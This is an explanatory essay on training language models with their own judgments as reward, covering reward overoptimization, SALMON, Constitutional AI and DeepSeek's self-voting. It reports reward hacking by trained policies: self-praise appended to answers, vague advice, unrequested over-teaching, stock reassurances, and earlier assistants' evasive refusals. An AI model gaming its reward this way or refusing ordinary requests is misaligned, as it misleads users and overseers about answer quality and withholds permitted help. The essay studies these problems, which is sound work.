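# Self-improvement of language models without human labels: can a model's own reward damage what it learned in pretraining?

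## What it means for a model to train on its own judgment

In language model research, self-improvement means further training in which the model itself judges which answers are good. It can score its answers against written principles, pick the better of two, or treat its most frequent answer as correct. These judgments replace human ratings or an answer key. But they are only a proxy for quality, and training reinforces whatever they favor, including mistakes. Training may also damage abilities unrelated to the task.

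### How a score changes a model

A language model begins with pretraining, which adjusts its parameters until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both name George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, then runs on through the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a calendar entry for 2009, while Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

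Much of that further training has come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard method at OpenAI. People wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. A team of 40 contractors also ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts. These rankings were used to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score, with higher scores for preferred answers. The language model then trained on 31,000 further prompts, with only the reward model scoring its answers. Raters preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

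The practice stage is a loop, and many self-improvement methods keep the loop and change only the source of the score. The model being trained is called the policy, written π. For a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y. Each pass through the loop has four steps.

1. The policy generates several complete answers, or rollouts, to each prompt in a batch.
2. Some source gives every rollout a score r(x, y).
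3. The program subtracts the average score for that prompt. What remains is the advantage, A(y) = r(x, y) − E[r(x, y′)], where y′ stands for the policy's answers in general.
4. An update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, in proportion to the advantage.

Suppose four rollouts score 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so the first three each get an advantage of +0.25 and the last gets −0.75. If all four score 1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The calculation doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so a wrong answer with an above-average score becomes more likely, just as a right one would.

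Left alone, the loop will push the policy as far as the score allows. The usual brake is a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, write out the full objective, which training tries to maximize:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score. The second contains the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers sampled from the current policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as the policy favours answers that were rare under the starting model. The coefficient β sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the starting model.

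Standard algorithms compute the penalty for diverging from the starting model only on prompts from the current training task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on how much performance on an earlier task can drop, but the bound depends on the divergence measured on that earlier task's text. A model training on algebra can therefore stay close to its starting point on algebra while the penalty does not directly limit how far it drifts in French.

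### Why drop the human labels

The most obvious reason to train a model on its own judgment is that human labels are expensive. Sun and colleagues count 27,540 human demonstrations and 1,418,091 human preference annotations for Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat. Preference data also becomes outdated, because as the policy changes, it produces answers that the old reward model misjudges. Meta's team collected new preferences weekly over five rounds.

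The other reason is that people can't grade everything. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that human annotation offers little signal where models already outperform humans, and that a frontier model has no stronger model to grade it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that superhuman performance will eventually require training on problems whose solutions nobody knows.

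Training a model on its own judgment can improve it only if that judgment carries information missing from its usual answers. The hope that it does rests on the claims that pretrained models hold knowledge they don't reliably express and that checking an answer can be easier than producing it.

There is decent evidence for the first. *Inside-Out* (2025) tested factual knowledge in three models, comparing scores computed from each model's internal workings with scores from its outward behaviour. The internal scores revealed more knowledge in every case, by a relative 40% on average. However, I don't think this is straightforward support for self-grading.

 

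A reward computed from a model's answers is itself outward behaviour, and may miss exactly the knowledge that stays inside.

For the second claim, Song and colleagues define a measure called the generation-verification gap. It equals J(f[w]) − J(f), where J(f) is the average true quality of model f's answers and J(f[w]) is the average after reweighting those answers by the model's own verdicts. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 40 of them right, and its own check keeps 50, of which 30 are right. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, a gap of 20 points, and training on the kept answers can pass that gain to the model. If the check keeps right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero and the kept answers give the model no information about correctness.

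Their measurements, on base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, are mixed:

- On school mathematics the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly all methods of checking. With stable methods, the gap relative to the remaining room for improvement grew with pretraining compute.
- On 3,610 trivia questions the gap stayed below one percentage point at every size of Qwen-2, including the 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% correctly.
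- On small sudoku puzzles only the largest models gained, but they gained a lot. Qwen-2 72B solved 9% unaided, and filtering added 17 points.
- When they repeated the cycle on mathematics, the gap shrank almost to nothing within two or three rounds. The variety of answers shrank too, possibly because models settled on wrong answers to some questions.

Some of the accuracy gained in the first round also came from models learning the required answer format, so a large early jump with any method may partly have the same cause.

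*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) qualifies the trivia result. Davidson and colleagues taught invented facts to eight open models and found that every family learned to recognize a fact before it could produce it. This gap opened after a little exposure and usually closed with more. But their main test had models judge candidates supplied from outside, whereas Song and colleagues had models sift their own answers, which is harder and is what self-training requires.

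### Two harms, three measurements

Training on its own judgment can harm a model in two ways, and either can happen without the other. In error amplification, the model repeats mistakes from its self-generated training signal more often or more confidently. In capability erosion, it loses abilities the base model already had, including ones unrelated to the training task.

A hypothetical model trains on arithmetic word problems and can also translate. The phrase "a third more than" appears in 40% of the problems, and the model misreads it in 60% of its answers to those problems. It solves the other problems 80% of the time. If the model grades itself and its grading shares the misreading, training leads it to misread the phrase every time, while its accuracy on the other problems rises to 95%. If it trains with a perfect answer key instead, it learns to read the phrase correctly, but the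 updates disturb parameters that translation also relied on.

| Source of the reward | Average reward | True accuracy | Translation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own verdict | 0.72 → 0.97 | 64% → 57% | 70 → 70 |
| A correct answer key | 0.64 → 0.95 | 64% → 95% | 70 → 50 |

The top row shows amplification without erosion, and the bottom row shows the reverse. All three columns are needed to tell them apart. The first is the proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for real quality. It is always available, but it looks excellent in both rows. The second is true accuracy on the task, which requires known answers, at least for testing. If accuracy stalls or falls while the proxy reward rises, the policy is reward hacking. The third is the scores on unrelated tests, which are the only direct evidence of erosion, so an experiment that omits them can't rule erosion out.

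Training on human labels can also damage what a model learned in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues found that such training lowered scores on reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation, an effect they called an "alignment tax". Mixing in updates on pretraining text removed much of the decline. Showing that a model's own reward caused the damage therefore requires a comparison run with a better reward and otherwise the same training.

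When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the earlier facts collapsed, while the ability to recognize them declined slowly. A test that only measures whether a model recognizes correct answers could therefore miss a good deal of forgetting.

Measuring KL divergence would be easier than running all these tests, but the evidence below supports using a jump in KL only as a reason to run them, not as a replacement. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that how much a model forgets tracks its KL divergence from the base policy, measured on the new task, and that reinforcement learning forgets less than imitating fixed examples because it tends to find solutions with small divergence. The paper leaves open why the link exists and whether it holds at frontier scale. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and drops in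 performance on other tasks, and some larger shifts did less harm.

### What happens when training pushes a proxy too far

The classic measurements come from RLHF and predate most work on self-made rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a policy can optimize a learned reward before real quality suffers. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

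The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling (draw n answers, keep the one the proxy likes best): R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly over-optimization reduces it. If the formulas hold, the gain is gone at 4 times the peak's KL for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held up to n = 60,000.

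Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL. Random noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score fell, since under their simple noise model it would still rise, only more slowly. They attribute the fall mostly to the policy producing outputs for which the patterns the proxy learned no longer hold. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, but this stops being true beyond a length that none of its training examples reached.

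Later work has found the same curve in more settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, one marked as better) without a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), treats reward hacking as an instability built into training on proxies at scale. That claim seems stronger than the curves support, since better proxies did reduce the problem.

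Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The gain therefore grows very slowly with data, since doubling log M requires squaring M. Raising the KL budget much beyond log M increases the risk of over-optimization without increasing the achievable gain.

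The effect of the KL penalty is less settled. In the 2022 experiments, it acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared penalized training with a method that has no reference model to constrain it. The penalized runs stayed stable, while the other method over-optimized badly at one model size, at divergences that two other sizes tolerated. These findings are compatible, because a penalty may be no better than stopping at the right time but still help when the right time is unknown.

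In the formula of Aouad and colleagues, M counts comparisons labelled by the gold source, so a model that labels its own pairs adds nothing to M. This should worry users of self-made rewards, but it doesn't mean pretrained models will gain nothing, because the proof assumes a starting policy with no information about quality, and pretrained models have some. Any information about quality in the model's own labels must already be in the model. When the same model both answers and grades, each update can also change how it grades.

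When the first wave of self-improvement methods appeared in 2022, critics objected that fine-tuning a model on its own outputs could amplify its existing failures of capability and alignment. They acknowledged that experiments up to then had found more benefit than harm.

### No human labels is not the same as no outside signal

An outside signal is any information that doesn't come from the model being trained. Outside signals include human labels, another model's verdicts, results from a program that checks answers, and a validation set with known solutions. A method that improves a model "without labels" may still use several of the other signals.

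Even a small outside signal can have a large effect on self-training. Song and colleagues note that if a model's verdicts are the opposite of the truth, a small set of correctly labelled answers is enough to tune how the verdicts count and turn them into a useful filter. Shafayat and colleagues, who reward agreement with the model's majority answer, suggest using a small labelled validation set to decide when to stop training. The labels then affect which version of the model is kept, even though they aren't used in the reward.

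Written instructions are also human input. Sun and colleagues list zero preference annotations for their assistant, Dromedary-2, but it depends on 6 worked examples and 31 principles that people wrote.

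## SALMON: a reward model that reads written principles

Some of the principles behind Dromedary-2 come from SELF-ALIGN, an earlier method by the same group that uses no reward. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) applied it to LLaMA-65b, a base model from Meta, and named the resulting assistant Dromedary. Because a base model tends to continue the pattern in its prompt, they wrote a prompt with 16 principles for a good assistant and five examples of an assistant following them. In one example, a user asks who the US president is in 2025. Before answering, the assistant writes "internal thoughts", in which it notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and picks out the rules on helpfulness, candor and dated knowledge.

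The model did most of the remaining work itself:

1. Starting from 195 seed prompts, the base model wrote new questions, including types that it could easily get wrong, such as those that need real-time information.
2. With the principles and examples in its prompt, it answered them.
3. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on these answers, leaving out the principles, examples and internal thoughts. It learned to answer in the same style without the long prompt.
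4. The fine-tuned model's answers were often too short, so they prompted it to write at length and trained the base model on the longer answers.

No step checks whether an answer is true. The principles can make the model more likely to say it doesn't know, but if it consistently gives a false answer to a question, step 3 trains it on that answer.

The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, are consistent with this. The share of truthful answers rose from 57% for the base model to 74% after step 3, but the share that were both truthful and informative rose only from 53% to 57%, so most of the additional truthful answers told the user little. Step 4 raised the share of truthful and informative answers to 61% but hurt performance on several multiple-choice tests. On one that involves choosing which of two answers is more helpful, honest or harmless, accuracy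 was 77% for the base model, 85% after step 3 and 83% after step 4. Sun and colleagues call this loss a "verbose tax" and leave its cause open. Their benchmarks covered truthfulness, these preferences and chat quality but didn't separately test coding or multilingual ability, so they provide little evidence about capability erosion.

### How the model labels its own answers

SALMON adds a reward to this method. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the larger LLaMA-2-70b using an updated SELF-ALIGN prompt with 17 principles and six examples. This time the questions came from existing collections, including 90,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a set of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The fine-tuned model was then both the starting policy and the judge of its own answers.

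The policy wrote two answers to each of about 9,800 prompts. It then received a second prompt containing both answers, marked (A) and (B), one principle, and a question about which answer was better. The program compared the log-probabilities that the policy assigned to "A" and "B" as the next token, so the policy did not have to write a verdict.

Language models often favor an option because of where it appears, so the program repeated each comparison with the answers swapped and averaged the two scores. Suppose the principle is conciseness and answer 1 comes first. The model gives "A" a probability of 0.70 and "B" 0.20, so answer 1 scores log(0.70/0.20) = 1.25. After the swap, answer 1 is option B, and the model gives "A" 0.50 and "B" 0.40, so answer 1 scores log(0.40/0.50) = −0.22. The average is 0.51 in favor of answer 1, less than half the first score. Swapping can't correct a mistake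 the model makes in both orders, such as treating a confident tone as a sign of accuracy.

The researchers wrote ten principles for this stage, so each pair of answers received ten scores. To build a training example, the program drew a random subset of the principles and reversed the meaning of some. Under the reversed conciseness principle, for instance, the response should avoid addressing the task directly. The program then used the principle with the largest score difference to choose which answer to mark as better.

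Sun and colleagues give an example with three principles, one of them reversed:

| Principle | Score of A | Score of B | A's lead | A's lead after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ethical (reversed) | 3 | 5 | −2 | +2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | +1 | +1 |

The largest difference is the 2 points on the reversed ethics principle, so A is labeled as preferred. If the ethics principle had kept its normal meaning, B would have won, even though A leads on the other two principles. Letting the largest difference decide makes sense if the model is usually right when its preference is strong, but one confident mistake can outweigh several correct but weaker judgments.

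If every principle described something good, the reward model could learn a general idea of quality without using the text of the principles. Reversed principles, such as one that favors the less ethical answer, make the correct choice between the same two answers depend on the instructions. Sun and colleagues also found that reversed principles helped the reward model apply prohibitions.

### From labels to a reward

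The reward model is a LLaMA model with one change: at the last token it outputs a single number instead of predicting a word. Its input contains the prompt x, the answer y and the selected principles P. It learns from the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons:

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, P, y⁺) − r(x, P, y⁻))]

Here y⁺ is the answer marked as better, y⁻ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If y⁺ scores 2 points higher than y⁻, the reward model gives it an 88% chance of being the better answer, and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If y⁺ scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the scores strongly toward the opposite order.

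The loss depends on which answer the judge preferred but not on how strongly, so a pair of answers that the policy could barely tell apart counts as much as a clear case.

SALMON includes the principles P in the reward model's input, whereas Constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier method, uses principles to guide the labelling but does not give them to the reward model. With SALMON, a researcher can change which responses the reward model scores highly by editing its prompt, without collecting new labels or retraining it.

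SALMON then trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. For each prompt, SALMON sampled three principles from a list of 14, and the reward model scored the policy's answer against them. The list shared some principles with the ten used for labelling and added new ones on topics such as privacy and numerical accuracy.

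Two rule-based terms entered the reward as well:

total reward = r(x, P, y) + language bonus + c · (answer length / 1024)

An automatic tool checked whether each answer was in the same language as the prompt, and those that were received the language bonus. Length is measured in tokens, and c was 5 for general questions, which rewarded longer answers, and −2 for reasoning questions, which penalized them. The researchers added both terms because their judge, which had not been trained with RLHF, sometimes had difficulty identifying the more helpful answer. They chose the length bonus because users and well-trained assistants tend to prefer longer answers.

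With this bonus, lengthening an answer to a general question from 256 to 512 tokens adds 1.25 to the reward. If the program adds the bonus to the reward model's raw score, that increase equals a lead that would make an answer a 78% favorite under the Bradley-Terry formula.

The KL penalty had a coefficient β of 0.02. Training covered the data twice, but the best results usually came after only 100 to 200 PPO steps. This fits the rise and fall that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured for other proxies, though Sun and colleagues don't publish a curve that would confirm it. Picking the best step requires a measure of quality other than the reward.

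### Three reward hacks and three prohibitions

The policy found ways to raise its score without giving better answers. Sun and colleagues describe three:

- It gave vague, high-level advice where the user needed a concrete solution.
- It praised its own answer at the end.
- It over-taught, adding explanation that the user hadn't asked for.

Sun and colleagues kept the same reward model and added a rule against each hack to its prompt, rather than collecting new human preferences. The rule against self-praise was "The AI should avoid commenting its own response."

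They tested this prohibition on pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people marked the better answer. In an adversarial version of the test, they added a few sentences claiming that the answer was helpful, accurate and safe. They evidently added these to the worse answer, since accuracy fell far below the 50% expected from guessing. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the human label.

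| Judge | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs with self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before PPO, asked which answer is more helpful | 68.4 | 44.2 | 20.0 |
| Reward model trained only on existing preference data | 71.8 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| SALMON reward model with helpfulness principles | 72.1 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| SALMON reward model with the prohibition | 69.8 | 66.9 | 89.8 |

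Adding a prohibition on self-praise to the prompt raised the reward model's accuracy on the self-praise test from 17.3% to 89.8%, which is strong evidence that it follows written instructions. The gain doesn't show that it judges the answers themselves any better. With the prohibition, it did better on pairs with self-praise than on the original pairs, because the praise now indicated which answer was worse.

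The second and third rows are less reassuring. Before training on the policy's labels, the reward model resisted self-praise on 56.3% of pairs. After training, with ordinary helpfulness principles, it did so on only 17.3%, close to the 20.0% for the policy that had supplied the labels. The most natural explanation is that the reward model learned this weakness from the policy. If so, error amplification had begun before the policy received its first reward. But Sun and colleagues don't isolate the cause, and the new prompt format may have contributed.

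The self-made labels mainly taught the reward model to change its preferences when instructed, and did little to improve its agreement with people. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness pairs rose from 71.8% to 72.1%. With harmlessness principles, the SALMON reward model reached 71.2% on harmlessness pairs, up from 70.3%. The policy itself reached only 54.3% on those pairs, even when prompted to pick the more harmless answer.

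SALMON still depends on human oversight. The researchers found the hacks by reading the policy's outputs, then had to describe each pattern in words. Writing one sentence takes far less work than labelling thousands of new pairs, but a person has to notice the hack first. If nobody does, training continues to reward it.

A prohibition also works only if the reward model can detect violations. Self-praise is visible in the text, but a false statement may look the same as a true one to a model that hasn't learned the fact. The 14 training principles already included instructions to provide factual information and avoid sharing false information, yet Dromedary-2 still fabricated information. The abstract's claim that changing the principles gives "full control" over the reward model's preferences is therefore too strong, at least where applying a principle takes knowledge the model lacks.

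The researchers' sample outputs suggest that over-teaching didn't disappear entirely either. One prompt is a question about what superposition is in quantum physics and how it relates to entanglement. Before PPO, the model answers in two paragraphs. After PPO, it writes four numbered sections and a summary, including a section on applications in computing and cryptography, which weren't part of the question. The length bonus rewards this kind of answer. Sun and colleagues say they cherry-picked their samples, so one example can't show how common such answers were.

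### Did the base model lose abilities?

Sun and colleagues compared Dromedary-2 with its base model and with LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta built from the same base model using large amounts of human feedback. Big-Bench Hard (BBH) tests difficult reasoning, with the model answering either directly or after writing out its reasoning. HumanEval tests programming, and TydiQA tests question answering in several languages. The TruthfulQA row counts answers that are both truthful and informative. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10.

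| Test | LLaMA-2-70b (base) | LLaMA-2-Chat | Dromedary-2 before PPO | Dromedary-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, direct answer | 53.1 | 43.1 | not reported | 51.4 |
| BBH, with reasoning | 57.7 | 52.2 | not reported | 66.3 |
| HumanEval | 31.5 | 35.0 | not reported | 40.6 |
| TydiQA | 63.5 | 27.9 | not reported | 64.3 |
| TruthfulQA (%) | 50 | 64 | 75 | 84 |
| MT-Bench | not reported | 6.88 | 6.91 | 7.37 |

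Compared with the base model, Dromedary-2 lost 1.7 points on direct BBH answers and gained on every other test for which a base score is available. LLaMA-2-Chat, which was trained on far more human feedback, lost 10 points on direct BBH answers, 5.5 on BBH with reasoning and 35.6 on TydiQA. So a model trained partly on its own judgments can keep the abilities these tests measure.

We can't tell from this comparison whether the self-made reward was harmless, because the reward affected the policy only during PPO and the four capability tests have no results from just before that stage. If SELF-ALIGN had raised the TydiQA score to 70 and PPO had then lowered it to 64.3, the published figures would look the same. Only the TruthfulQA and MT-Bench results isolate the effect of PPO. Both scores improved, but these tests measure something close to what the reward targeted, which was honest answers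 and good conversation.

Dromedary-2 and LLaMA-2-Chat also differ in several ways besides the source of the reward. The language bonus and a principle about replying in the user's language may have helped Dromedary-2 on TydiQA. LLaMA-2-Chat's low score on that test doesn't necessarily mean that it lost its knowledge of other languages. Sun and colleagues had seen weak assistants reply in English to prompts in other languages, which would lower a model's score even if it understood the question.

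The reasoning gain on BBH has a similar problem, because the policy practiced reasoning during PPO. The prompts included 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, without their answers, and prompts from collections of standard language tasks. The BBH results are therefore weak evidence about abilities unrelated to training.

The training method may also have protected the base model. Sun and colleagues used QLoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. This and the short PPO run limited how much the model could change. A longer run that updated every weight might have caused more forgetting. The later section on knowledge outside the training task discusses this possibility.

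MT-Bench has its own weakness, since GPT-4 is the only judge. The score rose by 0.46 after PPO, but the PPO reward included a bonus for longer answers, which the researchers had added because language model judges score them higher. Some of the gain may therefore reflect length rather than quality. The researchers left human evaluation for future work. On AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 also judges, LLaMA-2-Chat beat a reference model in 92.7% of comparisons, against 88.3% for Dromedary-2.

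Even the TruthfulQA comparison with the LLaMA models is imperfect. The LLaMA results come from Meta's paper, and Meta may have scored the answers with a different version of the GPT-3 grading model. The rise from 75% to 84% during PPO is more trustworthy, because Sun and colleagues evaluated both versions of Dromedary-2 themselves.

### Applying the reward directly to a base model

A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. Sun and colleagues skipped SELF-ALIGN and trained LLaMA-2-70b directly with SALMON for 20 to 50 PPO steps. They did this with three sets of principles, emphasizing helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, and measured how often each model picked the better of two answers.

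| Category | Base model | Helpful principles | Harmless principles | Honest principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 90% | 92% | 86% | 92% |
| Harmless | 91% | 88% | 93% | 91% |
| Honest | 77% | 77% | 79% | 80% |
| Other | 88% | 77% | 77% | 88% |
| Overall | 86% | 84% | 84% | 88% |

Each set improved accuracy in its own category by two or three points. The helpful and harmless sets also lowered accuracy on the "other" questions by 11 points. The test has only about 220 questions, so each gain amounts to one or two questions and the drop to about five, which is too few to establish erosion.

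SALMON also tries to make LLaMA-2-Chat refuse fewer reasonable requests by removing the safety principles and training it for 100 steps with principles about helpfulness. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 6.88 to 6.95, but this measures chat quality, and the paper doesn't report the number of refusals.

### What "zero preference annotations" leaves out

Sun and colleagues list zero human preferences for Dromedary-2, but that count excludes preferences other groups had already collected. Before training on the policy's labels, the reward model trained on 160,000 human preferences from HH-RLHF and another 160,000 preferences from SHP. The paper describes SHP as synthetic, although the initials stand for Stanford Human Preferences.

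The zero is defensible. The researchers collected no new preferences for this model, and their figure for LLaMA-2-Chat likewise counts the annotations Meta newly collected. Existing public data is also free to reuse. The zero is therefore a fair measure of the extra labelling SALMON needed, but a poor measure of how much human judgment shaped the reward.

The researchers added the existing preferences to help the reward model generalize and to prevent reward hacking, so they used an outside signal to prevent the harm that a self-made reward might cause. They report no run without this data, so SALMON can't show how a policy would perform with a reward model trained only on self-made labels. The accuracy figures suggest that the existing preferences mattered a good deal. Training on them brought the reward model to 71.8% accuracy on helpfulness pairs, and adding the self-made labels barely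 changed that. However, those test pairs come from the same dataset as half of the existing preferences, which probably raises the reward model's score.

The count of 31 principles is also incomplete. It adds the 17 from the SELF-ALIGN prompt to the 14 from PPO, but seems to omit the three prohibitions and the labelling principles that aren't in either list. These are only a few more sentences, but the prohibitions are some of the most useful human input in the project because the researchers wrote them after seeing how the policy had gone wrong.

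Sun and colleagues acknowledge that choosing principles is difficult, because principles can conflict and their value depends on the question. SALMON samples them at random, so it may pair an arithmetic prompt with principles about vivid language and creativity and leave out the one on consistent reasoning.

The SALMON paper also reports that Dromedary-2 sometimes hallucinates unverified information and makes reasoning errors. The researchers suspect that the reward model is partly responsible, because it starts from a model with the same gaps as the policy. When both lack a fact, the reward model can give a high score to a confident but false claim. For the same reason, SALMON can't supply knowledge missing from the base model or update what has gone out of date since pretraining. They suggest bringing in outside information by giving the reward model fact-checking tools and the assistant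 document retrieval.

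## Self-judging in the training of Claude, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models

SALMON's use of written principles goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed before it released its first Claude model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant, without any human labels for harm, to decline harmful requests. Their earlier assistant had learned from human ratings and often gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", because the raters had rewarded evasion. They also wanted to state the training goals in a form people could read, instead of leaving them implicit in tens of thousands of ratings.

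### Constitutional AI: revisions, then comparisons

The method starts from a model that has learned from human feedback only to be helpful, so it will assist with almost anything.

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful output, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbor's wifi.
2. An instruction asks it to identify what is harmful about its answer.
3. Another instruction asks it to rewrite the answer and remove the harmful content.
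4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 to get four revisions, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random.
5. The researchers fine-tune a fresh pretrained model on all the revisions, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

Of the 182,831 provoking prompts, people wrote 42,496 and a model wrote the rest.

Large models did about as well when they skipped the critique in step 2 and were only told to rewrite the answer to be less harmful. In samples from the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revised answers were generally less harmful than the originals. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the model could diagnose its own mistakes. Each further revision raised the harmlessness score and lowered the helpfulness score.

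The second stage replaces human preferences about harm with a model's preferences. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt. A separate feedback model, usually a pretrained model with no assistant training, then judges the two answers under one principle. SALMON later used much the same two-option format.

Unlike SALMON, Constitutional AI also keeps the strength of each preference. If p is the probability that the feedback model gives to answer A, and d is A's lead in the reward model's score, the loss for that pair is

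L = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

The loss is smallest when the gap between the two scores, d, equals log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the preference label. For a label of 75%, the target lead is therefore 1.10 points. For a label of 100%, no finite gap minimizes the loss, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Bai and colleagues found that graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

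They also tried having the helpful model reason step by step before choosing. Its reasoning usually ended in a firm verdict, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities used as labels to between 40% and 60% helped. With a 60% label, the loss is lowest when the preferred response scores only 0.41 points higher than the other, so no single verdict can pull the scores far apart.

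Constitutional AI removed human labels only from the harm part of the reward, as intended. The final reward model learned from 182,831 machine comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Human judgment also shaped the helpful model that wrote the first drafts, and people wrote the principles and the worked examples in the prompts. The feedback model finished labelling before reinforcement learning began, so it didn't change along with the policy.

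### How good is the evidence for AI feedback?

Crowdworkers tested these models, whereas SALMON had no human evaluation. They talked to two models at once and chose the better response, making 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness. They found the models trained on AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human labels for harm, with little loss of helpfulness.

However, the comparison somewhat favored AI feedback. Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to prefer an answer that engages with a sensitive question over one that evades it, if both are harmless. The human labels used to train the rival model were collected before that instruction, and Bai and colleagues suspect that those labels rewarded evasion. New human labels collected under the instruction might have worked as well as AI feedback.

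Too much training also led to reward hacking. The policy became overly harsh toward people who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers. They report that the responses seemed to improve, but they did not measure the change. The paper's main tests rate only helpfulness and harmlessness in conversation, so they provide little evidence about capability erosion.

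The review *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes later work in which AI feedback made models more harmless but sometimes less correct. It also describes work suggesting that many of the reported gains from AI feedback came from using a judge much stronger than the model being trained. A stronger judge is an outside signal, so those gains are weak evidence about self-improvement.

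The review also describes human feedback as noisy but low in bias, and AI feedback as consistent but high in bias. This difference affects error amplification because a reward model trained on labels from ten raters can average out most of their mistakes if those mistakes are unrelated. When a single model makes the same mistake on every pair, the reward model only learns that mistake more reliably as labels are added.

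### What Anthropic has published since

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic tested whether a single sentence, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace the list of principles. The largest dialogue models became harmless assistants with this principle alone, although detailed principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm. With only one sentence, what gets rewarded depends almost entirely on what the feedback model already associates with "best for humanity", including any errors it picked up in pretraining.

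In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude. It said that Claude uses the document to create training data, including rankings of possible responses, so self-judgment still plays some part in Claude's training. But in the announcement Anthropic didn't explain which version of Claude ranks which answers, how much the rankings count relative to human feedback, or how a model trained without them would differ. Claude's commercial success doesn't show what difference the rankings make, because the rest of its training contributed to that success too.

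### DeepSeek: counting the model's own votes

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, came closer to having a model judge its own answers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), its researchers used rule-based rewards where a program could check the answers, as in some mathematics and coding tasks. For broader questions, they adopted the constitutional approach, having DeepSeek-V3 itself judge the same answers several times and using its combined votes as feedback.

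Voting averages out random variation in a model's judgments, but it also makes a consistent misconception look more certain. It improves a label only when each vote is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose each vote on a particular pair of answers has a 70% chance of being correct. The majority of five votes is then correct 84% of the time. If each vote has only a 40% chance, the majority is correct 32% of the time.

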